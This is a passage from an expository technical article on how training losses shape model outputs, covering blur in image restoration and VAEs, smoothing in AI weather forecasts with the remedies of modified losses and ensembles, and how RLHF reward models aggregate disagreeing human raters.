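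This result concerns losses that compare one output with one original. It doesn't apply to proper scoring rules, which score a whole predicted distribution.

Blau and Michaeli also defined the best perceptual quality that any restorer can reach at a given level of distortion. For most common ways of comparing distributions, this limit is a convex curve, so near the lowest possible distortion, a small further reduction in distortion causes a large loss of perceptual quality. They compared 16 super-resolution methods using six measures of distortion, some of them designed to reflect human judgement. On every measure, no method had both the lowest distortion and the best perceptual quality. Among the methods closest to the limit, those with lower distortion had worse perceptual quality.

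### The cost of drawing a plausible image

One way to get the distribution right is to draw a random image from those that fit the input. For a given input, let $m$ be the mean of the possible originals, $X$ the true original and $X'$ the random draw. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-X')^2]=\mathbb{E}[(X-m)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(X'-m)^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[(X-m)(X'-m)]$$

The last term is zero, because the draw is independent of the true original once the input is known. The first two terms are equal, because $X$ and $X'$ have the same distribution. The draw's expected squared error is therefore exactly twice that of the average, which lowers PSNR by 3 decibels. Chen's coin toss between two branches, which had twice the expected loss of the midpoint, is a special case.

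A restorer can match the distribution of the originals perfectly with at most twice the minimum squared error, and sometimes with less. In another of Blau and Michaeli's examples, the original and the noise are both Gaussian. If both have variance 1, the best estimate under squared error is $Y/2$, where $Y$ is the noisy observation. Its error is 0.5, but its variance is also 0.5 instead of 1. Returning $Y/\sqrt{2}$ instead gives the right distribution with an error of only 0.59, compared with 1 for a random draw from the posterior.

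However, a restorer could match the overall distribution of images by returning random photographs unrelated to the input. A useful restorer must also be consistent with its input. In super-resolution, for example, shrinking the output should reproduce the small input image. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) explain in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* that only a restorer that draws at random from the possible originals, with the right probabilities, can be both perfectly realistic and perfectly consistent.

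### Blur in variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and reconstructs the image from it. It generates new images by decoding random codes. The encoder gives a distribution of codes $q(z\mid x)$ for each image $x$, and the decoder gives a distribution of images $p(x\mid z)$ for each code $z$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)]-\mathrm{KL}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

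averaged over the data, where $p(z)$ is the distribution of random codes used to generate images. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second limits how much the code can reveal about the image. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the image.

A VAE's decoder usually defines a Gaussian with a fixed width, which turns the reconstruction term of the loss into squared error. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the decoder's best output for a code is then the average of all the images that could have produced that code. If two faces have overlapping codes, the decoder returns a blend of them. The ambiguity arises because the VAE's code cannot record everything about an image, whereas in restoration it arises because the damaged input is missing information.

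In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models* (2017), Zhao, Song and Ermon use this argument to dispute an earlier view that maximum likelihood causes the blur. They blame encoders that give the same code to different images whose distribution a single Gaussian cannot describe. They built a multi-step VAE with a progressively more expressive encoder, and it generated sharp bedroom images even though they trained it on pixel-by-pixel squared error. Squared error therefore produces blur only when the code leaves the image uncertain.

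Shared codes most directly explain blurry reconstructions. But *Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) points out that a model can reconstruct images fairly clearly and still generate blurry new ones. One possible reason is that the random codes used for generation differ from those the encoder produces, and the decoder has had little training on codes the encoder rarely produces.

*Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (Bredell, Flouris and colleagues, 2023) offers a rival explanation based on frequencies. An image is a sum of waves, coarse ones for large shapes and fine ones for edges and texture, and its squared error is the sum of the waves' squared errors. In natural images, power falls roughly with the square of frequency, so waves ten times finer have about a hundredth of the power. Leaving out the fine waves therefore adds little to the loss.

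Bredell and colleagues estimated the blur in each reconstruction during training and gave more weight to the frequencies it had weakened. On 64-by-64 pictures of faces, this reduced LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual distance, from 0.166 to 0.125 and raised PSNR from 22.5 to 23.2. Some blur remained, which they attributed to limits such as the short code.

Holding the encoder fixed makes the two explanations easier to separate. The best output of a sufficiently flexible decoder is then the average of the images that share a code, even if the loss gives some frequencies more weight than others. Reweighting can therefore sharpen images only by changing what the code records or by helping an imperfectly trained decoder. Bredell and colleagues trained the encoder along with the decoder, so their loss may have increased the fine detail recorded in the code. They also tuned the penalty on the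 code separately for each loss, which may have changed how much information it held. The frequency argument can explain which details a short code leaves out, and averaging explains why the decoder returns a smooth area in their place.

Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *Controlling Generative Models with Continuous Factors of Variations*, searched for codes that made an already trained image generator reproduce a given photograph. They assumed that the code could not control the phase of fine waves in the image, meaning the positions of their crests. If a fine wave has amplitude $r$ in the photograph and $\hat r$ in the output, and the output's phase is random, the expected squared error is $r^2+\hat r^2$. This is lowest when $\hat r=0$, so a smooth patch has a lower expected error than realistic texture in the wrong position.

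Plumerault and colleagues therefore gave fine frequencies less weight, the opposite of Bredell's remedy. Across 1,000 photographs, the average LPIPS distance fell from 0.57 with squared error to 0.52 with the new loss. This suggests that the low weight of fine detail is not the only cause of blur, since reducing that weight further should then have made the blur worse. It helped here because the generator could already produce texture, and the new loss penalised misplaced texture less heavily.

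Decoders that sample images instead of averaging them give further evidence. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares a Gaussian decoder with a diffusion decoder, using the same encoder design, and reports much more faithful reconstructions from the diffusion decoder. In *Sample What You Can't Compress*, Birodkar, Barcik and colleagues (2024) drew ten reconstructions from a single code with a diffusion decoder. The reconstructions differed only in areas of fine texture, while large areas of similar colour stayed the same. The code had evidently left the texture undetermined, so averaging would blur it. But their sharpest results also depended on an extra perceptual loss, so sampling may not be the only reason for the sharpness.

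### Invented detail

These reconstructions do not reproduce the texture of the original scene. Birodkar and colleagues reported that their images had a lower PSNR than those from an adversarially trained decoder but scored better on a perceptual measure. Mathieu and colleagues found that their adversarial video predictions stayed realistic over longer periods but looked nothing like what happened.

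Plausible but incorrect content matters most when someone uses the image as evidence. *HalluGen* (2025) calls such content a fundamental failure of modern generative models and says it is especially dangerous when it affects lesions in medical images or solder joints in industrial inspection. Because these errors are hard to detect or measure, the paper introduces a diffusion-based system that deliberately creates them in medical, industrial and everyday images to provide test cases.

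A restorer that draws plausible images with the correct probabilities can still mislead. Suppose that one in ten patients with a given poor-quality scan would show a bright spot on a clear scan. The average of the possible clear scans shows the spot at a tenth of its brightness, which a doctor might overlook. A restorer that draws one of the possible scans at random shows the spot at full brightness in a tenth of its outputs. But whether it draws a spot is independent of whether the patient has one, so nine out of ten of the spots it draws are false, and it misses nine out of ten of the real ones. If the spot's brightness is 1, the expected squared error is 0.18 for the random draw and 0.09 for the average.

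Drawing several scans would show that the spot is uncertain, but many restorers always return the same output for a given input. Ohayon and colleagues proved that as such a restorer becomes more realistic and more consistent with its inputs, it must also become more erratic, so that tiny changes to an input can change the output greatly. They used this sensitivity to find alternative restorations of the same image, and showed that an attacker could exploit it to alter the decisions of a system that relies on the restored image.

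## Weather forecasts that smooth away storms

A machine-learned weather model predicts the next state of the atmosphere from recent ones, as a video model predicts the next frame. Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes two weather maps six hours apart and predicts the map for six hours later, which contains about 86 million values for quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity. Feeding each prediction back into the model extends the forecast to ten days. The models that first rivalled the best physics-based forecasts, in 2023, mostly minimised squared error, so they were trained to predict the average of the possible future weather.

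An average of possible weather outcomes is useful, unlike an average of several photographs, but it may show no storm anywhere on a day when a storm is certain.

### The double penalty

Suppose a storm will strike exactly one of ten places, all equally likely. Give a place the value 1 if the storm strikes it and 0 otherwise. A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong place has a total squared error of 2, because it is wrong both at the place it chose and at the place the storm struck. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Forecasting no storm has an error of 1. Picking one of the ten places at random is right a tenth of the time, so its expected error is 1.8. Forecasting a value of 0.1 for every place gives the lowest expected error, 0.9.

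The double penalty mainly complicates evaluation in physics-based forecasting, because a more detailed model has more features to misplace. When a model is trained on squared error, however, the penalty affects what the model learns to forecast.

### How much variability is lost

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive the size of this effect. Let $Y$ be the true value, measured as a departure from its long-run average and scaled to have standard deviation 1. Let the forecast $X$ also average zero, with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the truth. Then

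$$\mathbb{E}[(X-Y)^2]=\sigma^2+1-2\rho\sigma=(\sigma-\rho)^2+1-\rho^2$$

The limits of predictability cap $\rho$, but $\sigma$ can vary freely, and the error is lowest when $\sigma=\rho$. A forecast that is only partly right therefore has the lowest squared error when it varies less than the real weather. The table gives the errors for $\rho=0.6$ when the smoothed forecast is the conditional mean.

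| Forecast | Standard deviation | Correlation with truth | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average every day | 0 | none | 1.00 |
| Smoothed forecast | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Smoothed forecast scaled up to realistic variability | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Random draw from the possible outcomes | 1 | 0.36 | 1.28 |

The smoothed forecast has only 36% of the true variance. Restoring realistic variability multiplies the error by $2/(1+\rho)$, which raises it by 25% here but by less than 3% when $\rho$ is 0.95. This is a simple case of the perception-distortion tradeoff from image restoration.

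### Smoothing by scale and lead time

The squared error of a global weather map, like that of an image, is the sum of the squared errors at each wavelength, so the derivation applies to each wavelength separately. The counterpart of $\rho$ is the *coherence*, the correlation between forecast and truth at that wavelength, and the amplitude that minimizes squared error is the true amplitude multiplied by the coherence. Patterns thousands of kilometres across stay predictable for days, so they keep most of their amplitude. Smaller features become unpredictable sooner, so a model trained on squared error flattens them. Coherence also falls with lead time, so forecasts further ahead are smoother.

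Subich and colleagues tracked this process for temperature patterns with a wavelength of about 400 km in a coarser version of GraphCast. Early in training, the amplitude quickly fell to match the coherence. The two then rose together as the model's predictions at that scale improved. When training was extended to forecasts of up to 72 hours, the smoothing increased at the longer lead times. GraphCast behaved much like a model that minimizes its loss, unlike the video networks of Mathieu and colleagues, which scored worst on the measure they had been trained on.

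*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) compares ten AI weather models of very different designs. All the models trained on squared error lost energy at short wavelengths, which suggests that the loss matters more here than the design. But models with different designs can share training data and methods, so changing only the loss is a cleaner test.

### Retraining GraphCast with a different loss

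Subich and colleagues ran that test. For a single variable, squared error splits into two parts:

$$\sigma^2+1-2\rho\sigma=(\sigma-1)^2+2\sigma(1-\rho)$$

The first part penalises the wrong amplitude. The second penalises poor correlation, but it is multiplied by $\sigma$, so shrinking the forecast reduces that penalty. Subich and colleagues replaced this $\sigma$ with the larger of $\sigma^2$ and 1. The second part then no longer depends on amplitude for forecasts that vary less than the truth, so the best amplitude is the true one. At $\rho=0.6$, the modified loss is 0.96 for the smoothed forecast and 0.80 for the realistic one, so the realistic forecast now has the lower loss. The full loss makes this change at every wavelength.

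They continued training the published GraphCast model on data from 2016 to 2021, first on six-hour forecasts and then in stages up to 72 hours. This took about 26 GPU-days, compared with roughly a GPU-year to train a similar model from scratch. They tested the resulting model on data from 2022.

Retraining improved the model's *effective resolution*, the shortest wavelength at which its forecasts vary realistically, from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures use different criteria. In five-day forecasts, the original model had lost a quarter of the true energy at a wavelength of 1,250 km. The retrained model had no comparable loss, so Subich and colleagues set its limit at the wavelength where long forecasts began to have too much fine-scale energy. Retraining removed most of the smoothing, but the ratio of the two figures is not a precise measure of the improvement.

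Retraining made the forecast cyclones stronger but left their position errors unchanged, because large-scale, predictable winds steer a cyclone, while its strength depends on much smaller features. Five days ahead, both versions of the model placed Hurricane Ian, the most intense Atlantic hurricane of 2022, within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made it far too weak. Across that summer's tropical cyclones, the original model's winds fell further below observed winds as lead time increased. The retrained model's cyclones were about as strong as those in the weather analyses used to train it, which are somewhat too weak.

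Surface winds at North American weather stations improved similarly. The original model's winds were too weak across the whole range, especially in summer, while the retrained model's matched the analyses. Temperature extremes were already realistic in the original, probably because the model receives local elevation as an input, and elevation strongly affects temperature near the ground.

As a control, Subich and colleagues repeated the extra training with squared error, and the forecasts stayed smooth. Absolute error sharpened the medium scales a little but still smoothed the fine ones. The improvement therefore came from the new loss rather than the extra training.

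Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the loss in *FastNet* to a second, coarser model, built by the UK Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute. It also reduced the blurring there and strengthened the forecast winds of Hurricane Ian, while the root mean squared error rose by a few percent. A small rise is consistent with the formula, since most of the atmosphere's energy is at long wavelengths, where $\rho$ is close to 1. The new loss did not remove a false pattern at the spacing of the network's internal mesh. This pattern seems to come from the network's design, and a separate penalty on errors in horizontal gradients largely suppressed it.

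A model retrained this way still returns a single forecast. It may predict a storm of the right strength in the wrong place, and it gives no probabilities for the other places the storm could be.

### Forecasting a distribution

The other remedy is an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that each show one possible future. If 10 of 50 forecasts show a storm over a town, the estimated probability of a storm there is 20%. Physics-based ensembles run the same model from slightly different initial conditions and often add random changes to the model itself.

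*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) draws each ensemble member from a diffusion model, which repeatedly refines random noise into a weather map. GenCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based ensemble, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 97.4% of 1,320 measures. However, each member requires many passes through the network at every forecast step. Some other models need only one pass per step. They take random noise as an extra input and are trained on the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS).

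For a single quantity with outcome $y$, the CRPS of a forecast distribution is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\left(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{z\ge y\}\right)^2dz=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most $z$, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The integral adds up the squared errors of the forecast probabilities over every threshold. In the second form, the first term penalises distance from the outcome and the second rewards spread. If the forecast is a single number, the spread is zero and the CRPS is just the absolute error.

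Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town, with value 1, or miss it, with value 0. A forecast of 0.5 has a CRPS of 0.5 whether the storm hits or misses. An ensemble with half its members at 0 and half at 1 has a CRPS of $0.5-0.25=0.25$, where the subtracted 0.25 is the spread term. Chen showed that squared error removes any variability a model produces from added noise. The spread term in the CRPS prevents this, and the score is strictly proper for a single quantity.

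Training can estimate the score from just two members, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$\tfrac12|x_1-y|+\tfrac12|x_2-y|-\tfrac12|x_1-x_2|$$

If $x_1$ equals $y$ exactly, this estimate is zero for any value of $x_2$. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) therefore mixed in a small amount of a slightly biased version that also constrains $x_2$.

AIFS-CRPS is the ensemble version of ECMWF's machine-learned model, AIFS. Its members kept fine detail in ten-day wind forecasts, while the version of AIFS trained on squared error lost it. AIFS-CRPS scored 5 to 20% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most quantities in the lower and middle atmosphere, but often scored worse in the stratosphere.

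### Right at each location, wrong as a map

Weather models usually compute the CRPS at each location separately and average the results. Suppose two neighbouring towns each have a 50% chance of rain, and it always rains in both or neither. A model that forecasts rain independently for each town has the correct probability for both, so its average CRPS is as low as that of the true distribution. But half of its maps show rain in only one town, which never happens. If a river floods only when it rains in both towns, the model forecasts a 25% chance of a flood instead of 50%.

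Minka's independent model of two variables made a similar error because it couldn't represent the link between them. A weather model may be able to represent such links, but the average CRPS over a map is the same whether or not it does, so this loss is proper but not strictly proper for the map as a whole.

A network's design can lead it to learn how locations vary together, even when the loss scores each location separately. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trained Google DeepMind's FGN model on the CRPS at individual locations. On averages over areas up to thousands of kilometres wide, which depend on how locations vary together, its forecasts still beat GenCast's by an average of 8.7%. All the differences between ensemble members, across 87 million output values, come from a single list of 32 random numbers. Alet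 and colleagues suggest that with so few ways to vary, the easiest way to get every location right may be to learn how the locations are related. FGN is also larger than GenCast, but a smaller version with simpler training still beat GenCast on almost every measure. Some of FGN's humidity maps do contain a spatial error, a faint honeycomb pattern.

The problem is easier to see at finer resolution. Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2025) compared three losses in Bris, a Norwegian model with a 2.5 km grid over the Nordic countries, in *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid*. Squared error blurred rain showers together. The CRPS at each grid point produced sharp but noisy maps, with too much variation at wavelengths below about 10 km. Adding a CRPS on the waves that make up each map produced more coherent showers. The version without this term was also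 trained less on multi-step forecasts, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

*Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports the opposite error, that CRPS-trained models tend to have too little fine-scale energy. Seeing both errors is consistent with a loss that only weakly constrains fine detail.

The *energy score* assesses the whole map at once by replacing the absolute differences in the CRPS with distances between entire maps. It is strictly proper, but Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, found that it constrained fine detail no better than the ordinary CRPS. Scoring large and small scales separately helped much more, and the weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the choice of score. They used small models and short training runs, so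 results may differ for larger ones. Even so, a loss can have the right optimum and still change too little when a forecast gets the relationships between places wrong.

A loss on the whole map doesn't guarantee the right relationships between places either. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained a diffusion model to forecast sea level jointly at eight places on the US East Coast. The model beat random draws from past years on CRPS at every place, but did worse than them on a score based on differences between pairs of places. This shows that CRPS can miss errors in the relationships between places. It doesn't show the effect of training on CRPS, because the model was not trained on it.

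### When the average is enough

The average is the right forecast when the consequences of the weather are proportional to the quantity being forecast. For example, the expected total rainfall over a reservoir is the sum of the expected rainfall at each point, regardless of how rainfall at one point depends on rainfall at another. Averaging an ensemble also provides this forecast. If the members are independent draws from the true distribution, the average of 50 has an expected squared error only 2% above the minimum. A forecaster cannot recover the range of outcomes from the average alone.

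The average can mislead when consequences are not proportional to the quantity being forecast. For example, the energy carried by wind grows with the cube of its speed. If speeds of 5 and 15 metres per second are equally likely, the average speed is 10, but calculating from that average underestimates the expected energy by 43%.

Smoothing harms storm warnings most. Suppose a storm will strike one of ten equally likely places with winds of 30 metres per second, while the other nine have winds of 5. The average forecast is 7.5 metres per second everywhere, far below the Norwegian strong-gale threshold of 20.8, so no place receives a warning. A sharp single forecast produces a warning for only one place, which is the wrong place nine times out of ten. An accurate ensemble gives each place a 10% chance of the storm. A harbour that can spend $1,000 to prevent $20,000 of damage should act on any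 probability above 5%, so such a harbour should prepare in any of the ten places.

Ensembles can still miss the worst of a storm. In an update to their paper, Nordhagen and colleagues tested Bris on Storm Dave, which hit southern Norway in April 2026. Two days ahead, the model gave high probabilities of strong gales along the exposed coast but underestimated the peak winds. One likely reason is that the strongest winds came between its six-hourly forecast times.

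### What forecasting centres run in 2026

Forecasting centres run machine-learned models alongside physics-based ones. ECMWF made AIFS operational in February 2025, according to Garg and colleagues. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield report that by July 2026 ECMWF also had an operational AIFS ensemble, trained with a loss that scores different scales separately. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute has run the Bris ensemble four times a day for internal use since October 2025. Both ensembles take their starting conditions from physics-based systems, which combine observations with a short forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere.

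## What a reward model learns from raters who disagree

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how highly people would rate the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on human judgements, then fine-tune a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The raters often disagree. If half of them give a response 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5, a reward model trained on squared error predicts 3, a score nobody gave. It also predicts 3 for a response that every rater gave a 3.

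Such splits are common. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) analysed a dataset in which several people rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. Ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of responses, and 24% of responses received both low and high ratings.

### Learning from choices between two responses

Most reward models learn from choices between two responses instead of ratings. Even when raters give scores or say how strongly they prefer a response, developers usually record only which one they preferred, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Meta's Llama 2 also used the strength of the preference, but the Llama 3 team dropped this because the benefits were diminishing.

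The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a reward $r$ and predicts that a rater prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. When a rater picks A, the loss is $-\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)$, which is the log loss for a choice with two outcomes.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of raters picks A, and write $d=r_A-r_B$. The expected loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log(1-\sigma(d))$$

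The derivative of the loss with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d)-p$, so the minimum is at $\sigma(d)=p$, or $d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The loss therefore estimates the share of raters who prefer A, expressed as log-odds.

This can reverse the order of the mean values. In the example below, each rater picks the response they value more. Only differences between fitted rewards matter, so the table centres the rewards on zero.

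| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 1 | 0 |
| Value to the other 40% | 0 | 3 |
| Mean value | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Fitted Bradley–Terry reward | 0.20 | −0.20 |

B has the higher mean value, but the fitted reward favours A by $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. The fitted reward would be the same if the minority valued B at 300 or at 0.1. At 0.1, B's mean value would be only 0.04, and A would be better on average. Because all these populations make identical choices, no loss computed from the choices alone can recover the mean. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this holds even with unlimited comparisons.

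Choices carry some information about strength of preference if raters choose noisily, picking the response they prefer more reliably when the difference is large. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, represent each rater this way, with a separate Bradley–Terry model based on that person's values. In the example, members of the majority would then pick A 73% of the time and members of the minority would pick B 95% of the time. A would win about 46% of comparisons, and the fitted reward would favour B by 0.17. Raising the minority's value for B from 3 to 300 would increase B's lead only to 0.25, because the minority already picks B almost every time. If the minority were 30% of raters instead of 40%, A would win most comparisons however much the minority valued B.

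### More than two responses

With two responses, the Bradley–Terry model can match any split among raters. With three or more it often cannot, because a single reward for each response must fit all the comparisons. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, and red beats green unanimously. If the training data contain every pair equally often, the best-fitting reward for red is about 0.31 higher than for blue. The model then predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. This is the maximum-likelihood fit from a family of models that cannot match the data, like the wide Gaussian fitted to two peaks.

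The derivative of the loss shows which compromise the model reaches. At the optimum, every response $y$ satisfies

$$\sum_z\sigma(r(y)-r(z))=\sum_z P(y\text{ beats }z)$$

where the sum runs over all the responses and a response ties with itself. The right-hand side adds up the shares of raters who prefer $y$ to each alternative. Apart from a constant, this is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower. The function $\sum_z\sigma(t-r(z))$ increases with $t$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. Red has 7 points, blue 6 and green 2.

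Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the ranking result for raters who differ in ways that are missing from the reward model's input.

A Borda count depends on which alternatives are available. Without green, blue would have the higher reward, even though nobody ranks green first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising a third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. In RLHF, a language model usually generates the candidates, and many of them may be paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses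 that closely resemble others, but it requires a measure of how similar two responses are.

The Borda result also assumes that every response can have its own reward and that the data give the true share of raters on each side. In practice, one network computes all the rewards. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model restricted to a linear function of fixed features can rank a response below one that every rater considers worse. If developers replace each split vote with the majority's choice before training, the model instead ranks responses by how many rivals they beat, which puts blue first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result, that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each pair.

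### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on their choices gives lower scores to responses that mention the grant, even though the information only slightly inconveniences most users and greatly helps a few.

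Some disagreement is harmless. If raters' deviations from the mean value are independent and have the same distribution for every response, then under a mild further condition the fitted rewards rank responses by their mean values. Raters' random mistakes may fit this description, but opinions about the Pell Grant do not, because they vary much more than opinions about most other advice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory on options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was always worth its own number. An option above 0.8 was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability, so its mean value was still its number. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count instead of the mean. Option 0.5, for example, wins 60% of its comparisons and option 0.9 wins only half, so the option with the lower mean value gets the higher reward.

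They then used a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters had compared some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When a model is trained on both kinds of comparison, its input does not include which criterion the rater used. To expose this hidden context, they proposed *distributional preference learning*, which predicts a distribution of rewards for each response. The loss is the negative log of the probability that a draw from the chosen response's distribution exceeds a draw from the rejected one's. One version predicts a Gaussian, and a "categorical" version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced rewards.

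When the Gaussian version was trained on the helpfulness data alone, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variance in reward. The share was 77% for the harmlessness data alone and only 53% for the combined data. The method therefore detected the mixture of criteria without labels for them.

The researchers also tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to elicit harmful answers. They measured how often each model ranked a harmful answer above a safe one, and how often its rankings matched raters' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

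| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution did not help by itself. The categorical model ranked harmful answers higher more often than the ordinary model did when the score was the mean of its predicted distribution. It did so less often only when the score was the 1st percentile, which penalises answers that might be very bad. The experiment measured only these rankings, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them.

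### Predicting the spread of opinion

A Gaussian reward model predicts choices from the difference between two means divided by the combined spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and standard deviation therefore leaves the predictions unchanged. This means that the choices do not determine the absolute size of the spread, although the percentages of variance above are unaffected because they are ratios. To determine the absolute size, Fang and colleagues add two labels to each response, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. The probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds give two equations, which can be solved for the mean and standard deviation. The labels came from other reward models and from language models used as judges, so the recovered spread partly reflects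 how those models rate responses.

A Gaussian also has only one peak, so it cannot represent raters who split between 1 and 5. Wang and colleagues instead draw rewards from a small diffusion model, which can represent several peaks. They compared its predictions with the helpfulness ratings by measuring the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance was 0.80 points for the diffusion model, compared with 1.03 both for a single predicted number and for one fixed distribution used for every response. On correctness ratings, the diffusion model again had the smallest distance, but the fixed distribution did slightly better on two other measures.

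The predictions had several peaks for 63% of the responses that received both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those where raters differed by at most a point. Extra peaks are therefore only a rough sign of disagreement.

On a group of standard tests, the diffusion model averaged 66.2, compared with 62.3 for a single-number reward model with the same training data and underlying language model. The diffusion model ranked responses by the average of 32 sampled rewards, so the gain came from a better single estimate, not from the spread. Subtracting a penalty for spread improved the choice of the best response by less than 0.4 percentage points. The spread was more useful for deciding when to abstain. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of comparisons with the most uncertain outcomes, accuracy at picking the more helpful response rose from 80.8% to 88.1%.

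Even a perfect estimate of the distribution of ratings for each response doesn't show which raters gave which scores. Suppose two responses each receive a 1 from half the raters and a 5 from the other half. If the same people like both, half the users will dislike whatever the system offers, but if each half likes a different response, a system that offers both can give everyone one they like. The weather models scored separately at each town left out the same kind of information.

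*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) learns a distribution over reward functions, each of which scores every response, and fine-tunes a separate language model for each function. The method does not need to know who the raters are or sort them into groups. Where datasets do identify raters, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping a record of who disagrees with whom, and on which items, before deciding how a system should act on the disagreement. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which the mix of opinions in the population can be recovered from two comparisons per rater but not from one.

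### What a reward model should estimate

Mathematics determines which statistic a loss estimates, but which statistic developers should want depends partly on why the raters disagree. If the raters are making independent errors about the same fact, combining their answers reduces noise, and a single number loses little information. If they want different things, any single ranking favours some of them over others.

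Shirali and colleagues argue for learning the mean value. In one example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest mean value but the highest Borda count, since they win just over half of their comparisons. Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average value can be lost in the worst case by choosing the Borda winner. With noisy raters whose values lie between 0 and 1, the best response can have about $\beta$ times the average value of the Borda winner, where $\beta$ is large if raters reliably choose what they value more. No method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee a ratio much below $\beta/2$.

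Siththaranjan and colleagues, however, warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Strength of preference is also hard to verify. Maskin (2024) notes in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition* that an experimenter can check a person's claimed ranking by offering them a choice, but has no comparable test of how strongly they prefer one option to another. A rule based on reported values also gives people a reason to exaggerate, even when there are only two options.

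Maskin defends the Borda count as a way to infer strength of preference from rankings. Suppose 45% of voters rank $x$ above $z$ above $y$, and 55% rank $y$ above $x$ above $z$. The Borda winner is $x$, although a majority prefers $y$. If the 45% move $z$ to the bottom, $y$ wins. Maskin argues that a person who places $z$ between $x$ and $y$ probably sees a larger difference between them, provided that nothing distinguishes the options in advance. He proves that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that uses this information and meets several widely accepted conditions. The argument is weaker for reward models, because the number of responses ranked between two others may reflect how many paraphrases a language model generated. It also doesn't help in the example with A and B, because the Borda count is the same as majority rule when there are only two options.

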